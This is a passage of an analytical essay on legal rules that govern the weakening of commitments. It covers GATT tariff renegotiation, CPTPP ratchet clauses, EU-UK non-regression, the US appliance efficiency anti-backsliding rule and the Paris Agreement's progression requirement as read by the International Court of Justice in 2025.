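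The EU and the UK each opened renegotiations on all their quotas in 2018. Twenty-seven WTO members claimed an interest in the EU's quotas, and 21 claimed an interest in the UK's. On 21 December 2020, with talks unfinished and the UK about to leave the EU's customs regime, the EU announced that it would use paragraph 3 of GATT Article XXVIII to change its quotas from 1 January 2021 without agreement.

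The EU said it still wanted to negotiate and offered to extend the six-month period for retaliation. Without an extension, exporters would have had to retaliate by July 2021 or lose the right to. The EU later extended the period to July 2025. This preserves the exporters' right to retaliate, but the EU has the quotas it wanted in the meantime and so has little reason to hurry. The WTO still listed the talks as ongoing in February 2026. The UK also relied on paragraph 3 and declared its negotiations complete, although it had not yet circulated the results for certification.

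### The American withdrawal on gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people, had an online betting industry that sold largely to Americans. In 2003 it complained to the WTO that American laws shut its companies out. The United States had promised to open its market in "other recreational services", excluding only sporting services. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed with Antigua that the promise covered gambling, though American officials maintained that they had never intended to include it.

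After losing a further ruling on compliance in 2007, the United States announced that it would withdraw the commitment under Article XXI of the GATS. By the end of that year it had settled with the European Communities, Japan and Canada, which received commitments on warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and some international postal services. The American market in these services was largely open, so the settlements mostly guaranteed access that foreign companies already had.

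Antigua did not reach a settlement. In a separate proceeding over the original breach, it asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. Antigua imports so little from the United States that higher tariffs would mainly hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. Antigua got formal authorisation in January 2013, but years later it was still asking the United States for a settlement.

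The $21 million was a remedy for breach and does not measure what Antigua was owed for the withdrawal. Still, the larger economies were compensated for a commitment that most of them had not litigated over, while Antigua, which had won the case, was left with a right it found hard to use.

### Ways around the procedure

The United States has made one request under Article XXVIII since 1995, for nine lines of tobacco products. It did not use the procedure for its recent tariff increases, which Baldwin warned exceed its ceilings. For steel, it relied on a 1962 law that allows tariffs for national security reasons. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the security defence for an earlier round of those tariffs. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings have no binding effect.

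A government that is willing to break its promises can therefore avoid negotiating compensation and may never face authorised retaliation. Its partners can still retaliate without authorisation, and some have. The EU's steel measure suggests that a country that ignores the procedure can also help push others into using it. Legislators raised the duty to 50% partly because of the tariffs in other large markets.

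Governments can also use safeguards instead of renegotiating, and they clearly do so more often. In October 2026 the WTO's safeguards committee reviewed actions on 39 products, and its agenda had a record 48 items on safeguard actions. One safeguard can appear at several meetings, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 58 renegotiations. Safeguards also have an initial advantage, because exporters generally cannot retaliate during the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms. Under Article XXVIII, they can retaliate within months.

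### Who pays, and who is put off

The EU accounts for 14 of the 58 renegotiations and has not withdrawn any of them. The members that withdrew renegotiations were Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Suriname, Switzerland and Ukraine. Small economies have also completed renegotiations, including El Salvador, Honduras, Grenada and Moldova. A small country can weaken a promise for fairly little compensation if the product is narrow and few exporters care about it. The EU can also complete renegotiations over changes that many exporters oppose, or make those changes without completing the renegotiation.

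A country's size seems to matter more when it is the one seeking compensation. South Korea could raise its case at a summit and point to its factories in Europe, while Antigua had no comparable leverage.

It is harder to establish whether compensation deters governments. The list of 58 leaves out cases in which a government estimated the likely compensation and dropped its plan before notifying the WTO, raised its duty without exceeding the ceiling, or chose a safeguard instead. A low count could mean that compensation is an effective deterrent, but also that governments rarely needed the procedure or had easier ways around it. A better test would take industries that faced a surge of imports when the duty was already at its ceiling, and compare how often their governments renegotiated, imposed a safeguard, broke the promise or did nothing.

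## Clauses that forbid weakening

Under Article XXVIII of the GATT, a government can weaken any tariff commitment if it compensates its trading partners or accepts their retaliation. Some treaties and statutes instead forbid a government to weaken its commitment, whatever it offers in return. How much these clauses constrain a government depends heavily on the baseline they use and on who has the right to complain.

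### How a ratchet treats a 49% ownership cap

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement between countries around the Pacific and the United Kingdom, which joined later. Each member must generally treat investors and service suppliers from other members as well as it treats its own. Most countries have laws that fall short of this, such as limits on foreign ownership of airlines, and they can keep the ones they list. Any sector a country leaves off its lists is open to foreign companies on the same terms as domestic ones. The European Commission's *Positive and negative listing* calls this a negative list.

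The ratchet applies to the existing laws of this kind that each country lists in its Annex I. Under Article 9.12 in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a listed law keeps its exemption after an amendment only "to the extent that the amendment does not decrease the conformity of the measure" with the general rules. The clause is a ratchet because the comparison is with the law "as it existed immediately before the amendment". The services chapter uses the same wording.

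Australia's list, also published by Global Affairs Canada, includes a law that limits total foreign ownership of any Australian international airline other than Qantas to 49%. Suppose Australia raises the cap to 60%. It may do so because the law still discriminates against foreigners, but less than before. Five years later, a new government wants to restore the 49% cap. That would be a breach, because a 49% cap conforms less than the law immediately before the amendment, which is the 60% cap. Even lowering the cap to 59% would be a breach.

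The published list would still show 49%, because members can change their lists only through the agreement's formal amendment procedure. Anyone can find a WTO member's tariff ceiling in its schedule, but finding the current minimum under a ratchet requires tracing every change in domestic law since the agreement took effect. Sometimes even the starting point is unclear. Australia covers all its states' existing restrictions with a single entry, so a foreign investor who accuses a state of backsliding first has to establish what its law used to be.

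Qantas has its own 49% cap on foreign ownership. Until an Act of August 2014, Australian law also barred any single foreign investor from owning more than 25% of the airline, according to Global Trade Alert's *Australia*. The CPTPP took effect for Australia in December 2018, and Australia's list of exceptions does not include the 25% limit, so restoring it would now break the agreement.

A standstill clause compares any amendment with the law as it stood on a fixed date. Viet Nam had one for services during its first three years in the CPTPP. Under an annex to the services chapter, reproduced by Global Affairs Canada, the fixed date was the day the agreement took effect for Viet Nam. Viet Nam could therefore undo any liberalisation it had made since that day, but it had to give the other members 90 days' notice and could not withdraw a right from a foreign supplier that had already acted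 in reliance on it.

### Sectors that escape the ratchet

Annex II lists the sectors in which a country may "adopt new or more restrictive" measures, even if it has no restriction today, according to the notes published by Global Affairs Canada. If Australia had put airlines in Annex II, it could raise the cap to 60% and later cut it to 30%. Even in these sectors, a country may not use a new measure to make investors sell an existing holding because of their nationality.

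| Change to the ownership cap | Ratchet | Standstill from a date when the cap was 49% | Reserved sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 49% to 60% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| From 60% back to 49% | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| From 60% to 30% | Barred | Barred | Allowed, without forced sales |

The ratchet covers how far a country restricts foreign investors and suppliers, not how strictly it regulates business in general. After opening a sector, a government can still introduce new rules that do not discriminate, and the European Commission gives capital requirements for banks as an example. The ratchet therefore does not prevent a government from tightening its banking law every year, or from repealing it. Subsidies and government procurement are also outside the main rules on equal treatment.

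### Labour, environment and climate in the EU-UK agreement

After Brexit, the EU worried that if Britain relaxed its labour or environmental laws, British companies might undercut European ones while still selling into the EU without tariffs. The two sides therefore put non-regression clauses into their Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed their trade since the start of 2021.

Article 391, reproduced in Travers Smith's *Environment and Climate*, forbids either side to weaken its environmental or climate protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". The baseline is the level of protection at the end of the Brexit transition period, which IPPR's *What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers’ rights?* gives as 31 December 2020. A government can also violate the clause by failing to enforce its existing law. The labour clause, Article 387, quoted by the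 legal scholar Hervey, has almost the same wording.

The labour clause covers health and safety, working conditions, and workers' rights to information and consultation, among other things. A footnote in the treaty excludes social security and pensions. The environmental clause covers areas such as air quality, waste, chemicals and nature conservation. It also covers targets that were already in law in 2020 but fall due later, so a government could breach it by postponing a deadline.

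The definitions leave some room for weakening. The treaty defines environmental protection as the level a party's law provides "overall", so a government could argue that a stricter rule on waste makes up for a looser one on pesticides. It is unclear whether a panel would accept this. On the EU side, only standards common to all member states count. If Germany repealed a rule stricter than the EU minimum, Britain could not complain under Article 391.

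For climate, the EU's baseline is its old target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030, and Britain's is its share of that target. The EU has since adopted a target of at least 55%. Because the baseline is fixed, the EU could return to 40% without violating the clause, whereas a ratchet would have made 55% the new minimum. The two sides also agreed to "continue to strive to increase" their levels of protection. This commitment resembles the expectation in the Paris Agreement that each climate pledge will go further than the last, but it sets no amount or date.

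The rule on carbon pricing is stricter. Each side must have an effective system that covers electricity, heat, industry and aviation. This duty applies regardless of any effect on trade, so a government that abolished its carbon price would probably be in breach.

### When the failures are proved but the trade effect is not

For the other non-regression duties, the complaining side has to connect the weaker law to trade or investment. That may be feasible if Britain relaxes a safety rule for car plants, which export much of what they make, but it would be very hard if the rule were for hairdressers. The law firm Blake Morgan reports that some commentators worried from the start about how anyone would prove an effect on trade or investment. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, is more optimistic and takes the view in *Protecting workers rights using the UK EU Trade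 and Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that a potential effect is enough.

A dispute between the United States and Guatemala gives some support to the pessimists. Their trade agreement, CAFTA-DR, also covers the Dominican Republic and other Central American countries. Its Article 16.2.1(a), as quoted by CTIL, an Indian centre for trade law, requires each party to enforce its own labour laws, so a country could weaken those laws and still comply by enforcing the weaker ones. But the condition on trade is nearly the same as in the EU-UK agreement. A complainant must prove "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and that it was "in a manner affecting trade between the Parties".

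The United States asked for a panel in August 2011, and the panel delivered its final report in June 2017. The parties had suspended the case for long periods, a panel member had resigned, and Guatemala had disputed the use of redacted American evidence. The employers in the central claim included shipping companies and garment manufacturers, according to the CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017).

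The United States proved much of what it alleged about them. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, according to its conclusion as reprinted in the trade law blog post *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017). It still ruled for Guatemala on this claim because the United States had not shown that these failures amounted to a course of inaction that affected trade. It also rejected a separate claim about poor labour inspections because the United States had not proved enough individual failures.

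The panel interpreted the trade condition as met when a failure to enforce the law gives an employer some competitive advantage in trade between the parties. That can be hard to prove, because a foreign government needs evidence about private companies' costs and markets. The condition also does not take harm to workers into account. An employer who ignores an order to rehire a few dismissed workers may save little money, although the breach is very serious for those workers and may scare others away from joining a union.

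The Office of the US Trade Representative said that the panel had "incorrectly concluded" there was no effect on trade (Leonard, 2017, *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect*). Democratic lawmakers and the main American union federation took the result as proof that labour chapters in trade agreements do not work. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) calls the panel's interpretation relatively narrow and notes that many other agreements contain similar language. The United States, Mexico and Canada later dealt with the problem by reversing the burden of proof. Under their 2020 agreement, a panel presumes that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise.

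The EU-UK clauses should be somewhat easier to use than the one in CAFTA-DR, even without such a presumption. They do not require a sustained or recurring course of conduct, so a single new law could be enough. A national law also changes costs for every employer it covers, so an effect on trade is more plausible than in a case about 74 workers. But the complaining side would still have to argue about costs and markets, although most people care mainly about whether protection has fallen.

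### Paying for divergence

The EU-UK agreement also has a rule, Article 411, that works more like compensated renegotiation. It recognises each side's right to set its own policies on labour, the environment, climate and subsidies. But according to the text reproduced in *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), "significant divergences" in these areas may affect trade in ways that change the basis of the agreement. If they have a material impact on trade or investment, the side that suffers may take proportionate "rebalancing" measures, such as tariffs.

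Suppose the EU tightens its pollution limits for steelworks and Britain keeps its own at the 2020 level. Britain has not weakened its limits, so the non-regression clause does not apply. If lower costs then help British steelmakers win a lot of business from European ones, the EU could put a tariff on British steel. Britain would lose some access to the European market but could keep its limits.

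Article XXVIII would reach a similar result in a different order. It requires the government that wants a change to notify its partners and offer them something, while Article 411 requires the side that suffers to show the impact, start the process and hold consultations before taking measures. A Council decision reproduced by EU Monitor gave the European Commission the power to take these measures for the EU until a separate EU law on them came into force.

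Disputes under the two articles also go to different bodies. The agreement sends non-regression disputes to consultations and a panel of experts, and excludes them from its ordinary arbitration procedure. But Britain could use ordinary arbitration to challenge a rebalancing tariff. Within Article 411, the Council of the EU's text exempts only paragraphs 4 to 9 from arbitration, and these deal with reviews of the agreement's overall balance.

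### The American rule on appliance standards

American energy law has a bar on weakening with no trade condition. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set minimum efficiency standards for household appliances and other equipment. Since 1987 it has also forbidden the department to amend a standard to allow a product to use more energy or be less efficient. The same rule applies to water use for showerheads, taps and toilets. Lawyers call this the anti-backsliding provision.

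The main test involved central air conditioners. In its last days, the Clinton administration completed a rule that raised their minimum efficiency rating from 10 to 13. It was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 22 January 2001, two days after Clinton left office. The Bush administration postponed the rule and then replaced it with a minimum of 12. The department argued that this did not weaken the standard, because manufacturers did not yet have to meet 13 and 12 was still higher than the minimum then in force.

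Environmental and consumer groups and several states sued. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the 13 standard had become the minimum when the department published it as a final rule. The department could not lower it afterwards, even though air conditioner manufacturers did not have to comply until 2006. Without this reading, each new administration could have cancelled any standard whose compliance date had not yet arrived, and those dates are often years away.

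The provision binds the department, but Congress can override it. In May 2025 Congress and President Trump used a law that allows Congress to reject recent regulations to cancel several Biden administration efficiency rules, including one for tankless gas water heaters. That law also stops an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law to permit it. The department is now restricted in both strengthening and weakening the standards for those products.

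In May 2025 the department proposed to rescind or loosen standards for more than a dozen products. Any final rule that does so has to pass the test the Second Circuit applied to air conditioner standards.

On 2 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced a plan to "permanently end" appliance mandates, but it proposed only to change its procedure for setting standards. *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period, and an assistant secretary said the proposal was "about the future". It would not by itself rescind any existing standard. A consumer advocate quoted in *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (Walton, 2026) called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions". The anti-backsliding provision stops the department from lowering a standard but not from making it harder to raise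 one. The procedure can also change with each administration. According to *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026), the proposal would bring back a rule from Trump's first term that the Biden administration had reversed.

Opponents of a standard can also challenge the way the department adopted it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens because the department had bypassed public comment procedures, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. The court ordered the department to reconsider the rule, Farah reported in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (2026). In June, the Supreme Court had told a lower court to reconsider the gas industry's challenge to standards for water heaters and furnaces, Farah reported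 in *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs* (2026). Neither decision weakened a standard in the sense the anti-backsliding provision forbids. But a rule against weakening standards gives opponents a strong reason to sue as soon as a standard appears, because they will have few chances to remove it later.

### Who can enforce each clause

| Clause | What it compares | Must affect trade? | Who can bring a case |
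|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP ratchet, investment | Restrictions on foreign investors before and after an amendment | No | Other member governments, and foreign investors who suffer a loss |
| CPTPP ratchet, services | Restrictions on foreign suppliers before and after an amendment | No | Other member governments |
| EU-UK non-regression | Current protection with that of 31 December 2020 | Yes, or investment | The EU or the UK |
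| CAFTA-DR labour clause | A country's enforcement with its own labour law | Yes | Other member governments |
| US anti-backsliding provision | A new appliance standard with the last one published | No | People and groups the change would harm, including states |

An investor who bought 55% of an Australian airline under the 60% cap could take Australia to arbitration without its home government's help if Australia lowered the cap back to 49%. The investor would have to request consultations, wait six months, show a loss and bring the claim within three and a half years. Some CPTPP members have agreed with each other not to allow such claims.

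British workers are in a much weaker position. If Parliament removed one of their rights, they would need the EU to decide that the case was worth a dispute with Britain, and the EU's interest is in fair competition for European companies. The environment chapter does require each side to let people with a sufficient interest go to court at home, but only over violations of environmental law. Neighbours can sue a factory that dumps waste illegally, but not once Parliament has made the dumping legal.

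The air conditioner case went differently partly because organisations could sue on behalf of the people who would have paid higher electricity bills, and partly because the court had a simple comparison to make, between 12 and 13.

### Does a one-way rule punish experiment?

The main objection to these clauses is that they turn every trial into a permanent commitment. Suppose Australia thinks that a 60% cap has a 60% chance of bringing benefits worth $10 million a year, and a 40% chance of doing damage worth $20 million a year. Over ten years, the trial has an expected gain of $52 million if Australia can cancel it after one failed year, but an expected loss of $20 million if it cannot. A sensible government would therefore run the trial only if it could cancel it, even though its beliefs about the policy are the same in both cases. A later section examines the evidence on whether governments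 really do hold back for this reason.

Critics of trade agreements tend to make the point more broadly. *The CPTPP* (2024), a submission by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives to a review of the agreement, argues that members need more "policy space" to deal with climate change, health emergencies and the digital economy.

However, the arithmetic leaves out how permanence affects everyone else. A foreign airline is unlikely to buy 55% of an Australian one if the next government may force it to sell. A reversible trial might therefore attract no investors and fail for that reason alone. Similarly, appliance makers have less reason to redesign their products for a standard that may disappear after an election. The case for a ratchet is strongest where a policy works only if it prompts others to make long-term investments.

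Viet Nam's temporary arrangement met part of this concern while restricting the government less. It protected foreign suppliers who had already acted on a new right but left the government free to stop granting that right to others. An Australian government with the same freedom could let existing investors keep their 55% and apply the 49% cap to later investors.

A government has full freedom to experiment in the sectors it reserves, but it has to choose them when it negotiates the agreement. It may not foresee which industries will matter, and under a negative list, any industry it fails to mention is open by default. A cautious negotiator will want to reserve as much as possible, and the other countries will want concessions in return.

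A government could also give a trial an end date. If the Australian law set the cap from the outset at 60% until 2031 and 49% afterwards, Australia could argue that the return to 49% was part of the existing law and not an amendment. The CPTPP does not settle the question, but it protects the "continuation or prompt renewal" of a listed restriction, which implies that a country may lose one that it allows to lapse. Suspending the cap entirely for five years would therefore be riskier than writing both figures into one law.

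Emergency exceptions help only in unusual conditions. The EU-UK agreement lets either side take action it considers necessary for its essential security "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". This exception covers the non-regression clauses, but the agreement's general exceptions, for purposes such as protecting health or public order, do not extend to the labour and environment chapters. A government that concludes its 60% cap was a mistake has no emergency to invoke. It would have to ask the other CPTPP members to amend its list, and they would probably want compensation.

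## What the Paris Agreement requires of each new climate pledge

The Paris Agreement calls for each new climate pledge to improve on the country's last one, which is a higher standard than that of clauses that only forbid weakening. But lawyers disagree about whether a country that falls short has broken a rule, and none of the treaty's own review bodies can decide the question.

Under Article 4.3, each new pledge, or nationally determined contribution (NDC), "will represent a progression" beyond the party's "then current" one and is meant to show its "highest possible ambition". That level of ambition depends on a country's responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances, so a poor country may pledge less than a rich one. Article 4.11 lets a party adjust an existing NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Article 3 sets a broader expectation that all parties' efforts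 will progress over time, on finance and adaptation to a warmer climate as well as on emissions, but it adds no separate duty.

### Why negotiators chose "will"

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "should" makes a recommendation. *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Shmakova, 2026) traces how the verb in Article 4.3 changed. Under a February 2015 draft, parties "shall progressively enhance the level of ambition". Later drafts replaced "shall" with "will". The French text also distinguishes "shall" from "will", using the present tense for obligations and the future tense for progression.

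The choice of verb looks deliberate. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani counts eleven paragraphs of Article 4 that use "shall" and three that use "should". "Will" appears in three paragraphs, and two of those uses are simply predictions, such as that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries.

The United States, China and India opposed binding NDCs, while the EU and many developing countries wanted binding targets. In 2013, negotiators had already begun using "contributions" instead of "commitments", a change that Bodansky says left open whether the pledges would be legally binding. They also rejected a proposal for an international review that would approve each country's pledge. A duty to improve every pledge would have been hard to reconcile with these choices, because someone would have had to judge how demanding each pledge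 was. But using "should" would have made improvement look optional.

### Expectation, standard of care or obligation

If progression is only an expectation, as Bodansky holds, a country that submits its old target again disappoints the other parties but breaks no rule. The legal scholar Alexander Zahar is even more sceptical, writing that "whichever ambition a State decides for itself is its highest possible ambition". If so, nobody could show that a pledge was too weak for the country that made it. Zahar's argument is weaker against progression, because anyone can compare a new pledge with the old one if both use the same units.

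*The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard* (Mayer, 2024) takes a middle position based on due diligence. A duty of due diligence requires adequate effort but not a particular result, just as a doctor must treat a patient properly but need not cure them. Mayer argues that states already owe such a duty on climate change under the 1992 UN climate convention and other law. Article 4.3 creates no obligation of its own, but it can help a court decide whether a state has made enough effort. If a government's own advisers reported that a 60% cut in emissions was feasible, and the government pledged 45% without explaining why, the gap would be evidence that it had not been diligent.

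This approach relies on what the country itself considers possible, so a court need not work out the country's fair share of the global effort. Mayer thinks governments never agreed on how to calculate fair shares. The treaty's drafters considered dividing a global emissions budget among the parties and rejected the idea.

Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*, go further and treat both standards in Article 4.3 as legal requirements. They reason that NDCs are the treaty's main tool for limiting warming, so the temperature goal must guide each country's NDC. They also read the two standards together, which means the increase from one pledge to the next should match the best effort the country can feasibly make. On this reading, a country that could move from a 50% cut to a 70% cut but pledges 51% falls short, even though its new pledge is higher.

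The difference between the last two positions matters most when a country has a good reason to weaken its pledge. If Article 4.3 is binding in itself, a pledge weaker than the last is a breach unless a general legal rule excuses it. If the article only informs a duty of diligence, a country recovering from a war could submit a weaker pledge and still comply.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

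In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. Vanuatu led the request, and 132 governments co-sponsored it (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). The court delivered its unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025 (International Court of Justice 2025).

Some governments had told the Court that each country could decide what to put in its own NDC. The judges began with the two duties in Article 4.2, to submit an NDC and to pursue domestic measures, and held that both are binding. A party that submits no NDC is in breach, however hard it tried. The duty to pursue domestic measures requires effort, so a party can miss its target without breaching the duty, but its measures must be reasonably capable of reaching the target.

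The Court then held that Article 4.3 uses "will" in "a prescriptive sense", so a party's NDCs "must become more demanding over time". The judges did not define what counts as progression. They held that a pledge reflecting the highest possible ambition must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which they took to be 1.5°C. Each party must "do its utmost" when preparing its pledge. The Court called this standard stringent because of the seriousness of the threat, though it varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. One of the Court's reasons for limiting parties' discretion was that they must publish detailed information about their NDCs, a requirement that would be pointless if they could pledge whatever they liked.

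A government can still choose its type of target, its policies and, within limits, its level of ambition. But on the Court's reading, it has to show that its pledge is the most it could do, and it can no longer defend a weak pledge by pointing out that NDCs are nationally determined.

The Court also held that all NDCs, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This requirement is difficult to apply to any one country. If 195 pledges add up to too little, at least one is inadequate, but the total is not enough to identify which.

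Voigt and colleagues read the opinion as confirming that highest possible ambition is a legal requirement. Rajamani is more critical, despite having acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case, and argues that the Court's reading of "will" does not fit the rest of Article 4. On Rajamani's reading, the word is better understood as a prediction carrying a strong expectation. Rajamani also questions how the Court got from the duty to submit an NDC to requirements for its content. The Court had found that developed countries cannot comply with the 1992 convention by adopting climate policies as a mere formality, and it applied the same reasoning to NDCs, even though the duty there is to produce a document. Rajamani finds the specific standards for the content of pledges better supported, by climate science and by the findings of other courts.

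The Court also took the opposite view from Mayer, who had written a year earlier that nothing in the treaty's text requires an individual NDC to be consistent with the temperature goals. Advisory opinions are not binding, so a later court could still prefer Mayer's reading, though it would probably need to explain why.

### Lowering a target in mid-term

A country can also weaken a pledge between renewals. Mayer (2023), in *Progression requirements applicable to state action on climate change mitigation*, distinguishes active progression, which applies to a new NDC, from non-regression, which applies to an update of an existing one.

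Suppose a country pledges in 2020 to cut its emissions to 50% below their 2005 level by 2030. In 2023 a new government lowers the figure to 40%. In 2025 the country has to submit a target for 2035, and it chooses 45%.

The 2035 target seems to satisfy the progression rule, because Article 4.3 compares it with the "then current" NDC, which is now 40%. Yet the country is promising less for 2035 than it originally promised for 2030. If governments can lawfully weaken a target mid-term, any government can satisfy the rule by lowering its old target first. The Second Circuit closed a similar gap in American law when it held that an efficiency standard becomes the minimum when it is published, before manufacturers have to meet it.

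The legality of the 2023 cut depends partly on whether the revised pledge counts as a "successive" NDC. If it does, Article 4.3 applies directly, and 40% is plainly not a progression from 50%. If it is an amended version of the same NDC, Article 4.11 applies, which permits a party to raise its ambition and doesn't mention lowering it.

Shmakova relies on the drafting history to conclude that Article 4.11 rules out lowering a target. Various drafts would have let a party weaken its pledge in exceptional circumstances, for example after an extreme natural event or if it did not receive adequate finance, and negotiators dropped all of these exceptions. But they also dropped an option that read "No other adjustments allowed". A government could therefore argue that the negotiators declined either to permit or to prohibit downward changes, so the drafting history supports Shmakova's conclusion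 less firmly than it first appears to.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view to Shmakova's in an advisory opinion of May 2025, finding that regression is generally contrary to the Paris Agreement and permissible only in exceptional cases, with an objective justification. The International Court of Justice did not discuss Article 4.11 when it considered the content of NDCs, but its reasoning would make lowering the target to 40% hard to defend. The government would have to explain why the country could no longer manage the 50% it had thought possible in 2020. A change of government would not be an adequate explanation, though an economic collapse might be.

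A country that expects to miss its target despite a serious effort has little legal reason to lower it, since missing the target would not be a breach. But a government that has stopped trying, for example by repealing the policies meant to deliver a 50% cut, may be breaching its duty to pursue measures aimed at that target. Lowering the target to 40% would reduce what its remaining policies have to achieve.

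The example is also unusually simple, because every target is a percentage of the same year's emissions. Mayer reviewed the first round of NDCs and found that it would be extremely difficult to show that a country had breached either requirement. Countries changed the type of target or the data behind it. It is also unclear whether progression refers to the effort a country makes or the result it promises.

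### Who can check a pledge

The treaty's compliance committee could not rule on the cut from 50% to 40%. It can open a case on its own initiative only about certain procedural duties, such as submitting an NDC, and it may not consider what an NDC contains.

The committee follows up with parties that miss the deadline. Only 24 of the 195 parties submitted their new NDCs by the deadline of 10 February 2025, and the committee took up the cases of the other 171. It asked late parties individually what was delaying them, and the UN gave them until September. By the end of the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, that November, 122 parties had submitted. The committee cannot impose sanctions on the rest, but a letter is sometimes enough. In 2023, the Holy See submitted its overdue first NDC after the committee wrote to it.

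Teams of technical experts review each party's progress reports, but they may not judge whether an NDC is adequate. Each party must explain how it thinks its pledge satisfies Article 4.3, which at least gives others a public statement to criticise. Shmakova read the NDCs of fifteen countries and the EU and found that the most common explanation of ambition was simply that the pledge was ambitious.

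The global stocktake assesses adequacy only for all countries combined. In the first one, in 2023, the parties concluded that they were "not yet collectively on track" and recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. The stocktake could not allocate those cuts, because its rules don't allow a focus on individual parties. Each country must take the results into account in its next NDC, but it decides how. In a UN review of 64 recent NDCs, 88% of the parties indicated that the stocktake had informed their pledges. Rajamani notes that the vast majority of targets for 2035 are still incompatible with 1.5°C.

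The opinion makes the content of a pledge relevant to compliance, but the treaty's review bodies must ignore that content or consider it only in aggregate. Rajamani considers this the main weakness of what the Court achieved.

The Court held that the compliance committee does not replace the general law on state responsibility, and that a competent court could order a party with an inadequate NDC to adopt a proper one. But a government can bring such a case only against one that has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the countries with the weakest pledges can avoid being sued by withholding consent.

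### How courts and governments have used the opinion

National courts do not need that consent, and at least two have relied on the opinion. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled for Greenpeace Netherlands and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It found that Dutch climate policy was unlawful because it did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, quoted the opinion when it required authorities to consider climate effects before licensing coal-fired power plants. An appeal court has overturned that decision, and a ruling on the merits is pending.

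According to Rajamani, both courts used the opinion to support 1.5°C as the standard for judging a government's conduct. This standard is separate from progression, because a court can find a policy inadequate against a temperature limit without asking whether the country's latest pledge improves on the one before.

Governments have been more reserved about the opinion. The decisions adopted at Belém, four months after it was issued, do not mention it. Shmakova reports that the Arab Group blocked attempts to mention it in decisions on the fund for loss and damage, which helps developing countries deal with harm from climate change. Rajamani found that, among recent NDCs, only those of small island states, such as Tuvalu and Vanuatu, refer to the opinion.

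On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomed the opinion and called on all states to comply with it. The vote was 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran among the eight opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reported that supporters had toned down the text under pressure from major emitters.

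Parties are also negotiating what features every NDC should have, and those talks would be an obvious place to define progression. Shmakova reviewed their written positions and found that most want to keep their discretion and limit the talks to technical points. Many of the governments that voted for the resolution may therefore welcome the Court's standard in general but not want it applied to their own pledges.

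### No one to compensate

A weaker climate pledge (NDC) adds to a harm that all countries suffer, though some suffer far more than others, and no party is individually owed compensation for the change. In trade law, by contrast, a higher tariff ceiling hurts particular exporting countries, which can seek compensation or retaliate.

The International Court of Justice held that parties owe their main climate duties to all the other parties. Any party may therefore demand that a state end a breach and meet its obligations. Only an injured party can claim reparation for itself, and it must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its damage. A low-lying island, for example, would have to trace some of its flood damage to the ten percentage points that one country removed from its target. That would be much harder to prove than a loss of bicycle sales, though the Court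 did not think such claims impossible.

Reparation would also be a remedy for breaking the law, whereas compensation under Article XXVIII of the GATT is part of a lawful change. The Paris Agreement has no procedure for lowering a country's target in exchange for, say, giving more money to poorer countries. Retaliation in kind would also make little sense, because a country that answered a weaker climate pledge by weakening its own would add to the warming it was complaining about.

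## How a climate pledge can look stronger and allow more emissions

The International Court of Justice held that a country's climate pledges (NDCs) must become more demanding over time, but it did not say how to measure the change. The Paris Agreement leaves that to each country. A government can state its target in tonnes, as a percentage below a past year's emissions, as a percentage below a forecast, or as emissions per unit of economic output. It also decides which emissions to count. A new pledge can therefore keep or raise the headline figure while permitting more emissions than the previous pledge.

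### Brazil's revised figure for 2005

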